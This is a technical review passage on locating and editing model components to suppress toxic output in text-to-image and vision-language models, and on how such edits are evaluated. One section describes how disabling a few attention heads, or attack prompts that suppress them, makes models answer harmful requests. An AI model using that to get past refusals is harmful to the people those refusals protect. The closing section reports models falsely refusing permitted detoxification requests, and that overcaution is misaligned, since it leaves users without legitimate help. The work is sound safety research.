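To prevent toxic text, Staniszewski and colleagues replace the offensive part of the prompt with harmless text and give the edited prompt only to the layers that control wording. The rest of the model receives the original prompt. They tested this on 400 prompts, each containing a word from a public list of obscenities. They used OCR to read the text in the generated images and a RoBERTa classifier to score its toxicity.

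They compared the local edit with three alternatives. A prompt swap gives the harmless prompt to the whole model. A negative prompt names the offensive word as something to leave out. Safe Diffusion steers the picture away from a list of unsafe concepts. In the table, structural similarity (SSIM) and pixel error compare each result with the unedited model's picture.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | SSIM (higher is closer) | Pixel error (lower is closer) |
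|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Local edit | 0.003 | 0.79 | 48.2 |
| SDXL | Prompt swap | 0.000 | 0.66 | 79.4 |
| SDXL | Negative prompt | 0.052 | 0.71 | 78.0 |
| SDXL | Safe Diffusion | 0.222 | 0.81 | 49.5 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Local edit | 0.018 | 0.61 | 75.0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Prompt swap | 0.015 | 0.35 | 101.0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Negative prompt | 0.250 | 0.37 | 100.5 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Safe Diffusion | 0.555 | 0.73 | 64.3 |
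| SD3 | Local edit | 0.018 | 0.70 | 72.6 |
| SD3 | Prompt swap | 0.015 | 0.51 | 98.6 |
| SD3 | Negative prompt | 0.407 | 0.53 | 101.6 |
| SD3 | Safe Diffusion | 0.571 | 0.86 | 35.0 |

Swapping the whole prompt prevented toxic text slightly better than the local edit in all three models, but the local edit kept the picture closer to the original. Safe Diffusion often kept it even closer, but largely because it left the offensive word in place. Adding profanity and slurs to its list of concepts barely helped.

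The comparison has no row for the unedited models, so it does not show how much toxicity the local edit removed. DeepFloyd IF and SD3 also have identical toxicity scores for both the local edit and the prompt swap, and their OCR scores match too. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

SSIM and pixel error measure how closely a picture matches the original, not how good it is. Swapping the prompt may produce an equally good picture that looks different, and a user who never saw the original might not mind. Staniszewski and colleagues argue that the swap still loses emotion, because people often swear to express anger or frustration. They had SD3 draw a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with a toxic message, and used software to classify his expression. Swapping the whole prompt made him look less angry or fearful and more neutral. The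 local edit kept the emotion, though in some pictures anger shifted towards fear.

The method needs something else to detect and rewrite offensive prompts, so it has the same "yellow fever" problem. The researchers say it adds no computation. This is clear for SDXL, where three layers just receive different text, but less clear for SD3, where the model has to process the harmless prompt to produce the new keys and values.

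### Damping units in the attention layers

Kumar and colleagues wanted to make the model itself safe, so a developer could release it openly without a prompt filter. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words and keeps 100 of the words for testing. A good edit should garble the offensive words and leave harmless ones legible.

They adapted AurA, the damping method that SGM builds on, to the projections that compute keys and values, and in SD3 and FLUX also to those that compute queries. They scored each unit by how well its highest activation over all the denoising steps separated offensive from harmless prompts. The table gives the character match, in percent, between the requested word and the drawn one before and after damping. Infinity builds a picture at increasing resolutions instead of by diffusion.

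| Model | Harmless words | Offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |
| FLUX | 99.3 → 96.0 | 97.4 → 95.8 |
| SDXL | 43.7 → 35.8 | 42.5 → 34.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 84.3 → 82.1 | 84.4 → 81.9 |
| Infinity | 77.8 → 64.7 | 76.1 → 64.9 |

Damping hurt both kinds of word by similar amounts in every model. In FLUX, the offensive words stayed almost perfectly legible.

The researchers also tried editing only layer 10 of SD3, which patching had identified. (The two papers share two authors.) AurA had almost no effect there. Cutting the selected units' activation to 15% of its original level lowered the match by 18.0 points for harmless words and 18.7 for offensive ones.

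Replacing the text that reaches layer 10 works well, but damping the layer does not, probably because it handles lettering in general and passes on whichever word the prompt requests, offensive or not. Damping the layer blurs every word, while replacing the text changes the word drawn on the sign.

Two existing safeguards did no better. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder to treat unsafe prompts as safe ones, lowered the match in SD3 from 90.0% to 65.8% for harmless words and from 93.0% to 60.1% for offensive ones. ESD, which erases a concept by fine-tuning, works only with older models like Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could hardly produce legible text.

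### Retraining the text encoder

Kumar and colleagues proposed their own method, which also retrains the text encoder. They had GPT-4 find a harmless replacement for each offensive word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". They then trained SD3's two CLIP encoders to give a prompt with the offensive word nearly the same vectors as the original encoders give the harmless version.

The researchers conclude that this works better than the other methods, but the result depends on the measure. The character match fell by 30 points for harmless words and by only about 23 for offensive ones, when it should have fallen more for the offensive ones. The researchers rely more on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the closest stretch of drawn text into the requested word. This number rose by 0.75 for harmless words and by 2.05 for offensive ones.

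Both results could be right, because extra lettering around a correctly drawn word lowers the character match but does not affect the distance to the closest stretch of text. The retrained model may therefore often draw harmless words properly and surround them with clutter. But even on the more favourable measure, the final distances are close, at 2.45 changes for harmless words and 3.05 for offensive ones. A long slur with three wrong letters may still be readable, and the researchers' examples include an obscene phrase that is easy to recognise after the edit.

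Their reason for choosing the text encoder is also weak. The main text says AurA worked best in the encoder's MLP layers, but the appendix says it worked best in the image network's attention layers, and the AurA figures in the main comparison match the attention result.

### Reading single heads in the text encoder

All these edits change whole layers, units spread across many layers, or the text encoder. Other researchers have studied individual heads, but they looked at what a picture depicts rather than the words written in it.

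Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU* (not the CausalDetox group), detect unsafe prompts from the heads of the text encoder. For each head, they find the direction that best separates unsafe prompts from benign ones:

$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_b$ are the head's average outputs for unsafe and benign prompts, and $S_w$ measures how much the outputs vary within each group. For a new prompt, the detector measures how far each head's output extends along $u$, then averages over all heads.

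Some heads specialise in certain kinds of unsafe prompt. One separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from benign prompts, while another separated sexual and hateful prompts, but not violent ones. With the smallest encoder, the detector caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 0.9% of benign ones, taking under a millisecond per prompt. It did almost as well on adversarial prompts when its training data contained none.

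The benign prompts were all captions of ordinary photographs, and the researchers removed any that contained sensitive words. The unsafe prompts came from sources such as 4chan and a site where people share image prompts, so part of the task may have been to tell plain captions from other styles of writing. A request for a Renaissance nude or a battle scene would be a harder test of false alarms.

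Yiming Wang and colleagues also weakened the unsafe direction in every head. As they did so, blood on a man's face gradually came to look like oil stains. In another example, a naked woman turned away and covered herself, and at one point a slightly stronger edit abruptly changed the composition.

### Editing single heads in the image network

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to Head Pursuit's sign inversion. They ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1 by their relevance to a concept, such as material, and multiplied the heads' attention maps by −2, one head after another. In one picture of a copper object, the copper look vanished after they had edited the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had edited 71.

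Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to safety in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, a study of FLUX, which has 57 blocks of 24 heads each. They measured how strongly image regions attend to a given word in each head, and found that the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total. Blocking attention to the word "nude" in the top 5% removed the nudity from an example picture, while blocking it in the least sensitive 99% of heads did not.

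The full method identifies risky words while the model runs and reduces attention to them, using a lower threshold in the sensitive heads. On 100 sexual prompts, it cut detections to 45.9% of the original number, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. The total includes exposed bellies and armpits, which not everyone would call unsafe. But detections of female breasts also fell by only a little more than half, from 40.5% to 18.0% of the original total.

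Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report much larger reductions, mainly in the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. They focus on prompts that sound innocent but produce unsafe pictures, such as a request for spilled red paint that comes out looking like blood. About 10% of the heads carried nearly 70% of the importance in their analysis. For each selected head, they record its output on an openly unsafe prompt, $a$, and push its current output $v$ away from that direction:

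$$v' = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

When the head's output is orthogonal to the unsafe direction, the factor $\omega$ is zero and the edit does nothing. Suppose the output is $v = (3,4)$, the unsafe direction is $a = (1,0)$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The cosine between $v$ and $a$ is 0.6, so $\omega = 1$ and the new output is $(3-5,\ 4) = (-2,4)$. Removing only the unsafe component would give $(0,4)$. Like sign inversion, the edit makes the unsafe component negative, but it doesn't change the unrelated second coordinate.

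With innocent-sounding prompts, the share of pictures showing nudity fell from 98% to 3%, and the share showing violence fell from 65% to zero. Measures of picture quality and of fit to ordinary prompts barely changed. Huang and colleagues also compared five selected heads with five random ones. Of the 100 pictures that activated the selected heads most strongly, 96 were unsafe in the violence test, compared with 19 for the random heads. This shows that the selected heads respond to violent content, but it doesn't show what editing random heads would do.

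Basile and colleagues propose steering generated images with heads chosen by Head Pursuit. For written insults, a first step would be to search layer 10 of SD3 for a few heads that carry the wording. Any such heads would probably carry all words, not only insults, so whoever edits them would still need to know which words to replace.

### A target that software can read

Drawn text is unusually easy to study with patching. The offensive word is normally in the prompt, researchers can write a second prompt that differs only in that word, and OCR can check which of the two words the model drew. Patching relies on all three conditions. The researchers searched layer by layer, so patching identified a layer but does not show whether one or all of its heads are responsible for the drawn text.

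Replacing offensive words in the prompt doesn't work for obscene captions, because a plain request to describe a photograph contains none. A researcher could patch in keys and values from a harmless photograph instead, but the vision-language model might then describe the wrong picture.

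## Whether the selected components cause the toxic output

In all six cases, researchers score a model's components, edit those with high scores, and take an improvement as evidence that these components caused the problem. The cases differ widely in what the researchers edited and measured.

| Case | Model | Component | Selection | Edit | Share changed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
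| Head Pursuit (toxicity test) | Text-only | Attention heads | Fit between a head's output and a list of toxic words | Sign inversion | 8 to 32 of 1,024 heads (0.8–3%) | Toxic responses and words |
| CausalDetox | Text-only | Attention heads | Estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency | Steering vector | 5 to 36 heads (at most 3.5%) | Toxicity of continued text |
| Internal Activation Revision | Vision-language | Attention heads | Trial edits at seven layers | Steering vector | About 22 of 1,024 heads (2%) | Harmful answers |
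| Safety heads | Vision-language | Attention heads | Accuracy of probes trained on very few examples | None (a detector reads the heads) | None | Harmful requests answered |
| SGM | Vision-language | MLP neurons | How well a neuron's peaks separate toxic from non-toxic text | Damping | Over 72% of the neurons considered | Harmful descriptions |
| Text in generated images | Text-to-image | Attention layers | Patching | Harmless prompt for the chosen layers | 1 to 3 layers (0.2–0.6% of parameters) | Toxicity of drawn words |

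Only the SGM paper tested whether an edit makes a vision-language model describe pictures less offensively. SGM's edit is also the only one that changed most of the candidate components. In four of the cases, researchers chose components based on recordings of the model running normally. Only Internal Activation Revision and the work on generated images chose a location by changing the model and observing the result.

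An edit that reduces toxicity shows that the edited components can influence it. The stronger claim that toxicity is located in them implies that similar edits elsewhere would do much less, and that little toxicity would remain without these components. Inverting 32 selected heads in Mistral reduced toxicity far more than inverting 32 random ones, but between half and two-thirds of the toxic responses remained. Removing the 36 heads that CausalDetox ranked highest left more than four-fifths of the measured toxicity. The image generators come closest to meeting the standard, since patching three layers of SDXL changed the drawn word almost as well as patching all 70. But those layers control lettering in general, so the experiment did not locate anything specific to offensive words.

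### What a selection score finds

Heads selected by a score can have little to do with the behaviour, and comparing them with random heads may not reveal this. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested for both problems in Qwen3-VL-8B, using heads that attend to relevant parts of an image.

Their score is the average attention that a head sends to a target region of the image:

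$$M = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{examples}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in Q}\ \sum_{j \in T} A_{i,j}$$

Here $T$ is the set of visual tokens in the target region, $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $Q$ is the set of positions from which the researchers read the attention. They varied three choices on which published scores differ. The question either referred to a panel by its position or asked the model to find a named object. They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the generated answer. The images were either comic panels or photographs. This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings, and the researchers took the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads from each.

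Two random halves of the same data gave 96 to 99 of the same 100 heads, so the score is very stable when only the sample changes. A median of 84 heads stayed the same when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and only 49 when the positions changed. Repeating one version of the score could therefore give nearly the same heads each time and still miss about half of the heads that another reasonable version would select.

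The researchers then ran two tests on every set. For the steering test, they showed the model a grid of four pictures and made the selected heads attend to the picture with the correct answer, then to a wrong one. The steering score is the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the two cases. For the necessity test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell when the picture showed that answer, and subtracted the fall for an unrelated picture.

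In the necessity test, the two sets chosen from the tokens of a question about a named object scored 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets from the same layers averaged almost exactly zero. The selected sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random ones. No set chosen from the last token did better than the random sets it was compared with. The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so strong attention to an image does not show that a head is necessary.

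In the steering test, no selected set did significantly better than random heads from the same layers. The most necessary set scored 0.148, and the random sets compared with it averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could make the selected heads look either special or useless. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier papers on such heads each used a single random set.

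They rank each selected set among its random sets. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random set, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5. Head Pursuit used ten, so its lowest possible $p$ in any single setting is $1/11$, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Basile and colleagues otherwise used a sound control, and the advantage over random heads recurred on two sets of prompts. Median toxicity also changed fairly little when they inverted random heads. This suggests that random heads are much less erratic in that test than in the steering test, although results can vary widely around a stable median.

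The steering result may also depend on the strength of the edit. Kadir and Sonntag used the default strength from earlier work, which makes the heads attend almost entirely to the chosen picture. In a small trial at lower strength, several of the selected sets of heads seemed to do better than random sets. The choice of heads may therefore matter when the edit is weak, even if it makes no difference when the edit is strong.

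Two of their checks would be useful for toxicity. The first repeats the selection at different token positions. Head Pursuit averages a head's output over the whole prompt, while the safety-head detector reads it at the end, so each might select quite different heads if it used the other's positions. The second includes sets of components chosen to cause general damage. These sets scored at most 0.025 in the necessity test, so damage alone could not explain the selected heads' results. For Mistral, a researcher could find heads whose inversion harms fluency as much as inverting the toxic heads does, then check whether toxicity falls by the same amount.

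### Compensation by other components

When a researcher removes a head, later components may partly make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect in text-only models of several families and sizes. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score, $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$, with the change in that token's final score, $\Delta \mathrm{logit}$.

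$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \mathrm{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's score, removing it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token.

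Some of this compensation requires no other component to respond. Before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel,

$$\Delta \mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

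If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. LLaMA models use a variant of this normalisation that can have the same effect.

Other heads can also compensate for the edited ones. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Three heads copy the name into the answer, and two later heads normally make copied words less likely. When the three copying heads are removed, the two later heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the model's partial recovery, known as self-repair. Similarly, if an edit weakened the heads that promote a slur, a head that normally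 suppresses slurs might do so less, undoing part of the benefit.

Self-repair usually makes the effect of an edit smaller than the component's own contribution, so it is a poor explanation for the large falls in toxicity in Head Pursuit, which were measured after any compensation. Self-repair is a bigger problem for negative results. The 36 heads in CausalDetox may contribute more to toxic text than the measured effect of removing them, and a head that seems irrelevant on its own may matter when a researcher also removes its backup. Researchers could test for self-repair by editing the toxic heads while holding all later components at their original outputs, then letting those components respond and comparing the two results. None of the six studies appears to have done this.

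### The best place to edit

Knowing where a model carries some information may not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two locations for 652 facts in GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the representation of "Paris" until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

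Tracing did not reliably show where ROME edits would work best. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The comparison is limited because ROME reached an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. If an edit can override a fact almost anywhere in the model, success at one layer does not show that the model stores the fact there. Similarly, the success of Internal Activation Revision at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B does not show that refusal normally comes from that layer.

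Tracing results predicted edit success better when the edit resembled the tracing. In one variant, Hase and colleagues edited the model to restore the correct answer from the same noisy input used in tracing. Edit success was then related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better. The image generators fit this pattern. In SD3, the successful safeguard repeated the text swap tested in the patching experiments, while damping the same layer, a different operation, failed.

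Head Pursuit similarly matches its selection to its edit, since both concern what a head writes to the residual stream. This makes its selection more relevant to its edit than, for example, selection by a probe that only detects hostile prompts. The match doesn't show that heads are the best target, however, and Pettyjohn and colleagues got their most effective toxicity edits outside the attention heads.

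### From attention to MLP layers

An attention head might matter only because it passes information to an MLP layer that acts on it. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found evidence that refusal works this way. They studied 18 text-only models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant.

To measure recognition, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using what each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they decoded the stream $h$ with the unembedding matrix and compared the scores $z$ of two sets of tokens, $\mathcal{R}$ for refusing and $\mathcal{C}$ for complying:

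$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

The change in this number across a layer measures how much the layer pushes the model toward refusing. The researchers subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones, so a layer that pushed the model equally toward refusing both would score zero.

On average across layers, the probes did better on attention output than on MLP output in all 36 versions of the models. After training, the MLP layers contributed more to refusing harmful prompts than the attention layers did in all 18 models. Training strengthened this contribution without consistently improving recognition. It also moved the contribution toward the end of the network, raising the last quarter of the layers' share of the MLP layers' positive contribution to refusal from 23% to 64%.

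These measurements are correlational, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They ran a harmless prompt but replaced the outputs of several attention layers with those from a matching harmful prompt, which made refusal more likely. They then repeated the run while holding selected later MLP layers at their original outputs for the harmless prompt. If the attention layers acted through those MLP layers, the increase in refusal should shrink.

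Restoring the MLP output removed most of the attention edit's effect in three models (64% in Llama 3.1 8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma 4 12B), but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma, the attention edit raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLP output lowered it to 16.

A control supports a special role for MLP layers. On separate prompts, restoring MLP output removed 27% to 83% of the effect in three models, with swaps in both directions combined. Restoring attention output at the same layers removed at most 19% and increased the effect in two models. Which MLP layers were restored mattered less. In Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLP layers removed 74% of the effect on harmless prompts, compared with 82% for the selected set. Each model had only one random set, so this comparison has the weakness that Kadir and Sonntag warn about.

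The results don't show that heads only relay information. Weng and colleagues measured whole attention layers, in which the effects of different heads can cancel. Across the trained models, the net effect of attention layers was slightly against refusal, but individual heads could still have strong effects in either direction. Chu and colleagues found heads in late layers that push toward refusal. The results also concern refusal in text-only models, and toxic words may be produced through a different mechanism, particularly when an image prompts them.

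The effect of editing safety heads therefore probably depends on later MLP layers responding as usual. A steering vector calibrated in one model could have much less effect in another that detects harm equally well but has weaker MLP layers for refusal. SGM's reduction in offensive descriptions also shows that editing MLP layers can change what a vision-language model writes.

### Heads that control hallucination and reasoning

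The best evidence that a small group of heads can cause a fault in a vision-language model comes from object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose the heads by setting one component at a time to zero and measuring how much the probability of the hallucinated words fell in captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had written for 1,500 photographs. Removing attention layers had a much larger effect than removing MLP layers, the opposite of what the work on refusal might suggest.

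For single heads, they subtracted the effect on correct object words from the effect on hallucinated ones:

$$I_h = I_h^{\text{hallucinated}} - I_h^{\text{correct}}$$

If removing a head lowers the probability of both kinds of word by 0.02, the head scores zero, because it raises the probability of object words in general. Without this subtraction, editing the top 20 heads reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.8% to 41.8%. The subtraction changed which heads were in the top 20, and the same edit to those heads reduced the share to 29.6%.

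The selected heads gave nearly five times as much attention to text as to the image. The edit therefore blocks a head's attention to text whenever that attention exceeds a threshold, so the head can still use the image. The heads were selected using one collection of photographs, but the edit also worked on pictures of unfamiliar objects, where the share of toxic outputs fell from 43.2% to 35.6%.

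Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned different parts of the model. Fine-tuning the top 30 heads left hallucinations in 35.0% of captions, compared with 54.4% for 30 random heads and 56.3% for the whole model. So the choice of heads mattered, and changing more of the model did not help.

Researchers could select heads for toxicity in a similar way, by removing each head while a vision-language model writes toxic captions, then subtracting the effect on ordinary words from the effect on toxic ones. Unlike Head Pursuit's ranking, this score would distinguish heads that promote slurs from heads that suppress them, which would get negative scores. It would also include a head's influence through later layers, which Head Pursuit's ranking omits.

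A later study of the same model suggests some caution. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ranked heads by how much their attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, kept the 32 whose removal had the largest effect, and trained a small add-on restricted to those heads. On 200 photographs, 10% of captions contained hallucinations with the selected heads, compared with 40% with random heads from the same layers, which did no better than the unedited model.

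But in a separate test on 400 photographs, the same kind of add-on reduced the rate only from 37.0% to 26.5%, and captions shrank from 61 words to 28. A shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something that isn't there. The share of object mentions that were wrong also fell, from 15.6% to 10.4%, so shorter captions may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the selected heads may partly control the length of LLaVA's captions. An edit meant to reduce toxicity could similarly look more effective than it is if it shortened the captions.

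Heads also seem to specialise in other tasks. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, broke visual reasoning problems into 5,744 smaller questions and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. They trained probes on every head and suppressed the top 10% of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the heads selected for arithmetic reduced accuracy on arithmetic questions to zero, compared with 66% when the same number of random heads were suppressed. Suppressing heads selected for an unrelated function did less damage than suppressing the relevant ones.

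In this case, the probes did find heads that a model needs, despite the doubts about probe accuracy that CausalDetox tries to address. On another test, a set of questions about photographs, suppressing the object-recognition heads cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 54% to 7% but left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at 55%. The larger model may be able to recognize objects without those heads, or the probes may have found the wrong heads in it. Jiang and colleagues also found that 18% of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. A similar share of toxic heads might also serve useful functions.

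These studies make it plausible that a small group of heads in a vision-language model has a large influence on toxic captions. The group may be harder to find in larger models. By one measure, Yang and colleagues classed 4.1% of heads as prominent hallucination heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, 2.3% in the 13-billion version and 0.3% in the 34-billion version. These versions also differ in their training and language models, so size may not explain the decline.

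### Safety that depends on a few heads

If a model's refusals depend on a few heads, an attack, further training or an edit made for another purpose can disrupt those heads and make the model answer harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this dependence in four text-only models. Disabling a modest number of heads made the models much more likely to give harmful answers, and successful attack prompts tended to reduce the activity of the same heads.

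The researchers then trained the models to spread refusal across more heads. The method adapts dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. While a model learned to refuse harmful requests, the researchers switched off each head with a probability of one half and doubled the output of the rest to keep the total about the same. The model therefore had to refuse using a different set of about half its heads each time. On harmless requests, they left every head on and trained the model to keep giving its original answers.

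After this training, disabling heads weakened refusal much more gradually. Four attacks on each of the four models had originally produced harmful answers in 38% to 100% of cases. The training reduced the rate to 4% or less in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and attack, but two attacks on Qwen2 still succeeded 21% and 8% of the time. Scores on general tests changed little, and the models did not become consistently more likely to refuse harmless questions.

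The main comparison is with the original models, so some of the protection may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads. Comparing against a model trained on the same examples with every head on would separate the two effects. The method also spreads refusal only across attention heads. If late MLP layers contribute much of the refusal behavior, as Weng and colleagues found, a model could spread refusal across many heads and still depend on a small set of MLP layers.

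The experiment also shows that training can change how concentrated a behaviour is in a few heads, so a group of heads found in one version of a model may lose its influence in the next. Concentration helps a developer suppress toxic words with a small edit, but it is risky for refusal, which should still work when a few components are damaged. Huang and colleagues trained on refusals and ordinary answers, so their results don't show whether similar training would also spread the promotion of toxic words across more heads and make an edit like Head Pursuit's less effective.

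## Side effects, unfamiliar inputs and other safeguards

Nearly all the evidence on these edits comes from classifiers or AI judges that score a model's output, and both make systematic mistakes. If an edit changes the kind of text a model writes, those mistakes can make the edit look more effective than it is.

### What toxicity scores get wrong

Perspective API supplied the safety scores for Internal Activation Revision and a secondary measure for SGM. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, stopped accepting new access requests in February and will keep it active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to score new outputs on the scale those studies used.

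Perspective scores were difficult to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, one of the two prompt sets used to test Head Pursuit, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone who scored an unedited model before the update and an edited one after it could have measured a large drop in toxicity even if the edit had no effect.

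Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, or roughly 80 to 100 words, so an insult near the end of a long image description does not affect the score. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) as hateful, flags too many reclaimed slurs, and misses implicit hate that takes background knowledge to recognise.

Other classifiers have similar problems. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a collection of queer slang in which every example is harmless. A classifier used to filter training data flagged 7.8% of the examples as toxic, and HateBERT, which is known for detecting implicit hate, flagged 31.2%.

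*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement between the systems and these community members, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The WildGuard system flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

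AI judges can be accurate overall and still miss hate against some groups more often. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four judges in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%. But when only the target of a hateful sentence changed, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. In their explanations for these misses, the judges often classified the sentence as a personal dislike, though they classified the same words about another group as hate speech. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the gap.

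Another judge, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. This error matters for vision-language models because a model that accurately reads out a racist placard is also quoting hate speech. If an edit made the model leave out the words on the placard, a judge like this could score the omission as an improvement.

A constant error rate is less of a problem when comparing an edited model with an unedited one. Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true toxic share is $p$, the judge will report

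$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, a true fall from 40% to 20% is measured as a fall from 38% to 24%, which understates the benefit. But if the edit only replaced slurs with implicit hate, 40% of the texts would still be toxic, and the judge might catch only 40% of those. The measured rate would then be 22%, an apparent improvement of 16 points when there was none. An edit chosen with a list of toxic words could easily have this effect.

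Toxicity scores also don't measure whether a harmless text answers the prompt. The near-gibberish from CausalDetox's strongest setting scored well, and so would a readable but irrelevant answer. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from bananas, which stood in for toxic content. Two standard steering methods made the model respond to the beginning of a story about an old man in a forest by writing about computer code. A toxicity classifier would have rated that text as harmless. Evaluations should therefore check relevance and fluency as well as toxicity.

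### When a model withholds too much

A content moderator may need a model to explain a hateful meme, and a victim of abuse may need help putting what happened into words. Both tasks require the model to express toxic content accurately, but none of the papers behind the six cases appears to test either one. The closest evidence comes from models that refuse or withhold answers for other reasons.

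*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested how nine language models responded to requests to make hate speech inoffensive. They refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include answers that added unnecessary moral advice. Texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data overall, and texts about religion 1.49 times. In the dataset with the highest refusal rates, only about a fifth of the refused texts contained swear words. The subject of a text therefore seems to trigger many refusals, and an edit that strengthens refusal could cause more false refusals for people who report abuse based on their nationality or religion.

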